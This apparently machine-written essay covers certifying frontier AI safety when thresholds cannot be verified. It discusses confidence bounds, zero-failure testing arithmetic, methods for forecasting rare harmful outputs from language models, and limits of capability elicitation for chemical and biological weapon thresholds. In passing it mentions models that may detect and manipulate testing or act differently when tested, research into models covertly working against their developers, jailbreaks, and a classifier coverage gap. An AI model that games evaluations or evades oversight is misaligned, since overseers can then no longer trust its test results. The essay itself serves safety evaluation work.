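# Certifying frontier AI safety when the required level cannot be fully verified

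## What a safety certificate claims and what it can know

Safety certification means examining a product against a stated requirement and signing the result. Airliners and nuclear reactors are certified before they enter service. Frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art, is only beginning to get something comparable. Some developers publish their own safety policies, and outside groups test some models before release. In autumn 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, pledges them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But certifiers will have to decide what to sign even though some of the requirements under discussion go beyond what any available test can check.

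Suppose a rule lets a developer release a model only if there is a negligible chance that the model will help someone cause mass casualties, and suppose an auditor must sign a statement that one particular model meets the rule. The example is invented, though not by much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the point at which AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. From then on, it recommends, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". (This is a recommendation to the whole industry. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the company does not commit to it unilaterally.)

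The auditor might have scores on sets of virology questions, a log from specialists who spent two weeks trying and failing to talk the model past its safeguards, a description of those safeguards, and a letter in which the developer vouches that the file is complete. If all of this evidence is favourable, the auditor can truthfully write that these specialists got no dangerous help from the model with the methods they used in those two weeks. But the rule covers everyone who will ever use the model, including anyone who steals it, and any method they might think of later.

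A *safety threshold* is the level of risk, capability or protection that a rule sets as the condition for developing, deploying or certifying a system. In the example, it is "negligible chance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses *evaluation* to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. The two weeks of attempted break-ins are an evaluation in this sense. An *attestation* is a formal statement, by a developer or an outside body, that a system meets a requirement. The *certifier* is whoever examines the evidence and issues that statement.

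The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define attestation more strictly, as a statement that fulfilment of the requirements "has been demonstrated". Electropedia's online vocabulary entry *attestation* (2013) reproduces their definition with small changes. Under this definition, if nobody can demonstrate that the model meets the threshold, there is nothing to attest, even if the model is safe. A note to the entry adds that an attestation conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee.

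*Assurance* is justified confidence that a claim is true. Engineers usually build it with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) discuss a safety case whose top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They note that a reader still has to ask how much confidence that claim deserves.

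### How safe, and how sure

Their analogy is a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. In the past, one in twenty such forecasts was wrong, so the forecaster could add "and I am 95% confident". The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, based on its track record, and is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability.

A developer can therefore claim with low confidence that the system poses no cyber risk at all, or make a weaker claim with more confidence. For instance, it might claim that the probability of the system causing more than a certain number of deaths is no more than some percentage.

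Which is worth more? One way to compare them comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Take an expert who has doubt *x* about the claim that a system fails on at most a fraction *y* of the occasions when it has to act. The expert tells us nothing else. The worst situation that fits this belief is one where the system fails at exactly the rate *y* if the claim is true, and fails every single time if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then at most

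y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

If one certifier is 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 occasions, the formula gives a bound of about 0.01, or one in 100. If a second certifier claims only that the system fails at most once in 1,000 occasions, but is 99.9% confident of it, the bound is about 0.002, or one in 500. The second bound is five times better, even though the claimed failure rate is a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the first bound comes from the certifier's 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to one failure in a billion at the same confidence would barely change it.

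Under the formula, an expert with no record of successful operation would need 99.91% confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000 to rely on a rate of one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful in practice until the system has run for some time without failure, after which the bound improves quickly.

The point survives under much gentler assumptions, though. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

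P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly any other value would raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below one in a billion, although in general extra uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. The true flaw rate may also be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

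Doubt about a safety argument matters when the argument claims that a risk is "negligible", because the doubt can easily be larger than the risk itself. It doesn't matter much for a claim like "there is a 10% chance of harm".

Confidence in a safety case also falls as the argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-part fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case and found that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. Their calculation assumes that the parts are independent and must all hold, and a case with several different lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each part. But a full safety case has many more than seven parts, and some of them are guesses about what people will do in the future.

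### Unverifiable and unattainable thresholds

The gap between claim and confidence is sometimes so wide that a requirement is out of reach, either because no one can meet it or because no one can demonstrate that a product meets it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) treated achieving a level of reliability and validating it as separate problems. They wrote that the requirements of the time for critical software were often near or beyond what the state of the art could achieve, and "more often" near or beyond what it could demonstrate.

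An *unattainable threshold* is one that no one can currently meet, whatever the evidence. An *unverifiable threshold* is one that a system may meet, although no available evidence can confirm that it does. Nuclear regulators want to avoid both problems. *Towards a Deductive Approach for the Safety Justification of Computer Based Systems* (Courtois, 2005) takes its motto from an International Atomic Energy Agency guide that calls for a dependable system and for the possibility of demonstrating its dependability to the regulator.

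Crossing the two questions gives four situations, and in each of them an honest certifier can sign something different, or almost.

| | Available evidence can settle the question | Available evidence cannot settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| **The system meets the threshold** | "This system meets the threshold", for a stated version and use | A weaker claim that the evidence does support, with an explicit note that the threshold remains unconfirmed |
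| **The system does not meet the threshold** | A refusal that names the failure | The same weaker claim and the same note |

The right-hand column has the same entry in both rows because a certifier whose evidence cannot settle the question cannot tell which row the system is in. Any statement the certifier signs must be true in both rows, which rules out both "the system meets the threshold" and "the system fails". A certifier who signs the first anyway has issued an *overstated attestation*, a claim stronger than the evidence supports. It remains overstated even if the system later turns out to have been safe.

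If the threshold is unattainable, every system is in the bottom row, and if everyone knows that the necessary protection does not exist, the certifier can refuse to certify. That decision is not hard to get right, though the developer may not welcome it.

The table does not show that evidence can be lopsided. A single working jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) proves that someone can break the safeguards, but a thousand failed attempts do not prove that nobody can. A certifier may therefore be able to discover that one system falls short of a threshold but never be able to confirm that another reaches it.

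### Where the gap comes from

Four things put AI safety thresholds out of reach.

1. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of any practical length. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.
2. Nobody can list all the situations in which people will use a general-purpose system. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.
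3. The model under test, or the person attacking it, may adapt. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own criteria but declines to guarantee it, citing "continually adaptive attackers" in one place and, in another, a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".
4. Some protection lies beyond present engineering. At the top of the five-level security scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for the research organisation RAND in 2024 stands Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) was still proposing an architecture for purpose-built facilities at that level.

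Rare failures, open-ended use and adaptation all make a threshold unverifiable. A threshold is unattainable if the engineering needed to meet it does not yet exist, and developing that engineering would probably make the threshold attainable but still unverifiable. Level 5 addresses attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is public, so a tester could not reproduce their methods to check the finished building.

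### Who signs, and two ways to be wrong

Developers mostly attest to the safety of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A judgement that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that a risk lies below a threshold, is called a *rule-out*. In its note on the determination, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying only on those assessments. The note thus disclosed some of the uncertainty in the rule-out, which a bare "below threshold" would not have done.

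Outside evaluators, the second group, have varying degrees of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and gave four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each has its own subject. Apollo, for example, examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it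 won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Findings on particular questions are not enough to certify that the risk is negligible.

The main government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found problems that developers then fixed. They also propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and judge the upper two "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, so every certifier currently takes part of the developer's account on trust.

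Any certifier can make two errors, passing an unsafe system or failing a safe one. If ten models have identical evidence but one falls below the safety threshold, the certifier can either pass all ten, including the unsafe one, or fail all ten, including the nine safe ones. Raising the pass mark only swaps one error for the other because all ten have the same score, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

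When the possible harm is mass casualties, the obvious policy is to fail any system whose safety is in doubt, but Anthropic argues that failing a safe system could reduce safety as well as hurt its developer commercially. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. The argument has some force where a single developer voluntarily holds itself to a threshold, but much less where one certifier applies the same threshold to every developer, because a refusal then gives nobody the lead.

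## How much testing a rare-failure threshold would need

The most direct way to get better evidence about a system is to test it more. How much more depends on how rare its failures must be. For a widely used product, they must often be very rare because it has so many chances to fail.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, worked through three cases. A nuclear plant's protection system might have to act 60 times in 30 years, so software that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 94% chance of never failing during the plant's life. One type of airliner might make 3.6 million flights. If its flight-critical software failed on one flight in 10 million, the chance of no failure across the fleet would be only 70%. A car model that sells a million units makes about 3 billion trips, and at one failure in a billion trips, the chance of no failure is 5%. Language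 models get even more use. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, language models process billions of queries a day, so a model that failed on one request in 10 million would fail hundreds of times daily.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a threshold allows at most one dangerous answer in 10 million requests. A tester sends the model *n* requests, picked at random from the kind it will get in use. If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* to be so large that a model failing at rate *p* would get through the whole run only one time in twenty:

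(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and *n* is about 4.6/p. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, handling 4,602 demands without failure supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 million requests, a tester needs 30 million tests without a failure, or 46 million for 99% confidence. The same formula works with hours in place of requests. Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Testing for that at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the requirement unreasonable. Even at that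 rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The 95% is the chance that a model right at the limit would have failed at least once in the run. The probability that this particular model is under the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the run.

These figures assume that the model produces no failures during testing. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p tests, because a model whose failure rate is exactly p must have no more than a 5% chance of producing zero or one failures. For the one-in-10-million threshold, that is 47 million tests, or 63 million if two failures are allowed. The tester has to fix the permitted number of failures in advance. If they plan 30 million tests, see a failure and then continue to 47 million, the model gets a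 second chance to pass, and the chance of passing a model at the threshold rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A test that permits no failures can also reject good systems. A model with a failure rate one-tenth of the threshold would still fail at least once in 30 million tests about 26% of the time. If the tester runs 47 million tests and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting that model drops to about 8%.

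Driverless cars fall somewhere between chatbots and airliners in how much testing they would need. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night, about twelve and a half years. In July 2025 Waymo announced that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. But it collected those miles in service, over successive software versions, so they could not have informed the original decision to let the cars onto the road. A stricter target would again make the test impractical. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses one death in 10 billion miles as an illustration, which by the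 same formula would require 30 billion miles without a death.

For a language model, 30 million requests is a small part of a day's traffic, so the number of tests need not be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar change for conventional software, where cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then became more prominent, such as whether anyone could trust the test set-up and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

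Reading 30 million chatbot answers by hand is impractical, so the oracle would have to be another program. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, people would have 300 answers to check, which is manageable. If it missed half of all real failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean run supports would only double. It would be worse if the oracle missed every failure of one kind, such as an answer in code or a plan split over several conversations, because a larger test would not reveal those failures.

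### Repairs and redundancy

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, asked in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) whether a cleverer procedure could avoid such long tests. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With ten copies running in parallel, about as many as projects can usually afford, the average time to the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years.

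The tester also learns little from waiting for one failure. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% or 2% chance of accepting the bad one. The test must run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

One possible shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Engineers have statistical models for this, but the returns diminish quickly because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the average time to failure rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and estimated that reaching 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require removing about 17 faults. Finding the last one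 would take around 22 billion test cases, or 42 years even at a thousand times operating speed.

Repairs also make earlier test results unreliable, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Retraining a language model after a failure raises the same worry, because the 30 million clean answers came from the previous version.

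The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams each write a version of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, a rate that testing can verify, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

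Butler and Finelli thought testing could not establish that versions of a program fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts joint failures at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a hundred-year test would probably produce no joint failures, and the tester would believe the system was about a thousand times safer than it was. Knight and Leveson did collect enough data, by running 27 versions of a much less reliable program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. AI developers make a similar assumption if they multiply the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a filter on its output, since the prompts that get past one might well get past the other.

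### What prior confidence can add

If tests alone can't support the claim, perhaps they can when the certifier already has good reason to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini examined this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's opinion and updates it on the evidence. They described the opinion about the failure rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

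R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

For an observer who begins with almost no opinion (a = 1, b = 0), this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t), which equals one half when t = t₀. So for this observer, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 90% chance of surviving some period, it must already have survived nine times as long. A single failure during testing raises the exponent from 1 to 2, which reduces the period it has an even chance of surviving to 0.41 t₀.

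Stronger initial belief in a system's reliability leads to greater confidence after testing, but most of that confidence was there before the tests. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

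Such a belief could come from the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous products, and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so five successes out of five give only 86%. This calculation generously assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have succeeded.

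The bound *x* + *y* − *xy* from Bishop and colleagues requires less from the expert, who states only a claim that the failure probability is at most *y* and a doubt *x* about that claim. But an expert who claims one in 10,000 and wants to rely on one in 1,000 can have a doubt of only about 0.001 − 0.0001, or 0.09%, which is why the confidence mentioned earlier was 99.91%.

The bound is severe because it allows for a system that fails every time, which a single clean test rules out. After *n* clean tests, the worst remaining case is a system with a failure rate of about one in *n*, which is still high enough to matter and could plausibly have produced no failures in testing. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 2,000. Before any tests, this expert can rely on a rate of only about one in 95. After 50 clean tests, the expert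 can rely on one in 1,745.

Starting from an expert's confidence avoids the 30 million tests only if the expert can justify that confidence. By the same method, an expert who starts out 99% confident in a failure rate of one in 10 million can rely on a rate of one in 5 million after only about 37,000 clean tests. Someone with no prior opinion would need about 5 million to expect a failure rate that low. The 37,000 tests remove only the worst possibilities, and the rest of the assurance comes from the original 99%.

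A fallback claim can help. Safety analyses often contain material that would support a weaker claim if the main one were wrong, and Strigini argues that regulators are right to want such a fallback. Suppose the expert is still 99% confident that the system fails no more than once in 10 million times, and is also certain that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The bound before any testing then falls from about one in 100 to about one in 900,000. Certainty is a lot to ask here too, but the fallback claim is a thousand times weaker and therefore much easier to test.

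No number of clean tests can bring the bound below the expert's original *y* unless the expert says more before testing begins. The expert could put a probability on a second, stronger claim, which the bound would then approach instead, though Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating such extremes. The expert could also assign some probability to the system having no faults. Bertolino and Strigini find a claim of perfection attractive because a program with a 99% chance of being faultless has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it is used. They consider such claims plausible for very simple programs, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a limit.

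It is hard to see what could justify believing that any language model has no faults. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small safety-trained models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five responded harmfully to fewer than 2% of the requests. The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model. Larger models with more safeguards may well do better.

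### Tests that resemble one another

The zero-failure bound assumes that the tests are independent, but test prompts rarely are. Testers often write a modest number of templates and have a program fill in the details. Suppose 100,000 prompts come from 100 templates, 1,000 from each. If the model handles one prompt from a template safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the later ones add less evidence.

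Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it by replacing *n* with an effective number of tests:

n / [1 + (m − 1) r].

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same template. The value of *r* runs from 0, where results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, to 1, where they are all the same. For m = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the denominator is 100.9, so the 100,000 prompts count as about 990 independent ones. A run with no failures then bounds the failure rate at about 0.3%, a hundred times the 0.003% calculated from the raw count.

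| Correlation *r* | Effective number of tests | Bound on the failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 9,100 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | about 990 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

(The correction is an approximation, and a rough one for very rare events, but the direction and the rough size are right.)

A run with no failures gives no information about *r*, because the tester estimates *r* by checking whether failures cluster in certain templates. Such a run is consistent with every row of the table. The tester could instead estimate *r* from a weaker model that does fail, or from a graded measure of how close each answer came to failure, but would then have to assume that the value carries over to actual failures of the model being tested.

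It isn't clear what value of *r* to expect. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so repeating one wording is a poor way to draw conclusions about others. Their finding also suggests that variants of one template may differ more than they appear to, which would make *r* smaller.

Attackers cause a worse problem than correlation. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, but attackers choose theirs. Suppose only one prompt in 10 million works. The model meets the threshold for random requests, but whoever finds that prompt can send it repeatedly or post it online, and the failure rate for people who use it may be close to 100%. Attackers don't need a special prompt if asking the same question 10,000 times is enough. No sample size fixes this, because the test estimates how often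 the model fails on random requests, not how often it fails under attack. The sample is also less reliable if the model can tell tests from real use, because it may behave differently in tests.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Even when no test fails, some prompts come closer to failure than others, and the zero-failure bound doesn't account for this. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this information to forecast failures in deployment from much smaller tests.

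They begin with the *elicitation probability* of a query, meaning the share of a model's possible answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A query whose sampled answers are all refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The method converts each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and ranks the queries by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reason to expect a regular pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then

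log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The forecaster fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score shows roughly how dangerous the worst query in 1,000 is, and further along the line is an estimate for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they give developers a false sense of security.

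The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were under two percentage points because many of the probabilities were tiny, but that is not reassuring when the threshold is one in 10 million. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method was correct in 75% of cases about when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

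For a certifier, the assumptions matter more than the error rates. The test and deployment queries must come from the same distribution, and the adversaries in the experiments did not adapt. The researchers could check the forecasts directly because the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the trend to hold at billions of queries, but nobody can check the forecasts at that scale.

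Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a reason to doubt that. They applied the method to real user prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast how likely a model would be to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

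They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the line stays straight beyond the last test result, and that the test set includes every kind of input found in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a million test prompts would probably include none, while 10 billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on the rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common prompts can do better.

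Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model rather than the forecaster. They fine-tune the model so that its worst results fall on the forecaster's line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The idea is clever, but it seems to need a training set that already contains the rare kind of input, and such a set may not exist for the failures that worry certifiers most.

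Other methods make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues use one called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to get an unsafe copy, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give some harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

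This gain is real, but it applies to the answers to a given request and doesn't help predict which requests people will send. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside certifier may not have. If the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original is capable of, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be detectable from the data.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an altered copy, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end badly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that some earlier methods need examples of the failure to get started, and finding those can itself be a rare-event problem. Comparing the methods is awkward because some return an estimate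 of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can handle zero estimates and can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently.

The only way to check any of these methods is to compare its estimates with direct sampling. Angell and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples per request, which is too few to confirm an estimate much below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli had found the same problem with models of software reliability. Experiments can show that such a model is wrong at moderate failure rates, but not that it stays accurate at very low ones.

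## What frontier AI thresholds require and what evaluations can show

Most thresholds for frontier AI describe something a model should not be able to help people do, such as make a biological weapon, or something it should not do itself, such as sabotage its developer's work. They don't set a failure rate. To find out whether a model can do something, testers ask it to do that task or a harmless stand-in. One clear success shows that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret because someone else might get better results from the same model.

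*Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% of the bugs on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem. In October 2024, it reviewed the first year of its safety policy and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make many attempts and counting the best one.

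Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Still, if testers look for a skill and don't find it, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and testers would find the skill nine times out of ten if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance drops to about 4%. If they would find it only half the time, the chance drops to about 18%. But nobody knows how often testers would find a skill that no model has yet shown.

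The problem is easier for misuse, because testers only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers would, not all of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further for the dangerous task. But testers lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and they may not have it at all against a state with secret expertise.

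### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test was whether a model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test is whether the model can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic releases its top model in two versions, Fable for general use and Mythos, with looser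 safeguards, for vetted users.)

Anthropic acted on the lower threshold before knowing whether any model had reached it. In May 2025, it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

Hong and colleagues (2026) later tried to measure the risk directly in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the first group and 6.6% of the second did.

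Four of the 77 novices with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need more than 600 people. The models tested were also those of mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

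Even a much larger trial wouldn't settle how much help counts as "significant", which the policy doesn't specify. Two certifiers could agree that a model doubles a novice's chances from 6% to 12% and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

No trial of this kind exists for CB-2. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the next model, Mythos 5.2, based partly on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has scored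 above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which the model did not necessarily cause. Some of the low scores might reflect poor elicitation, and a team with better software might do better. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. If nobody has said what score would cross the threshold, a 3 out of 10 is reassuring but doesn't show how much margin is left.

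Once a model reaches CB-1, the safety claim depends on its safeguards, including *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Classifiers can fail in ordinary ways. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in classifier coverage that it had missed for eleven months. Even careful testing of the classifiers would not have measured the risk from traffic that never went through them.

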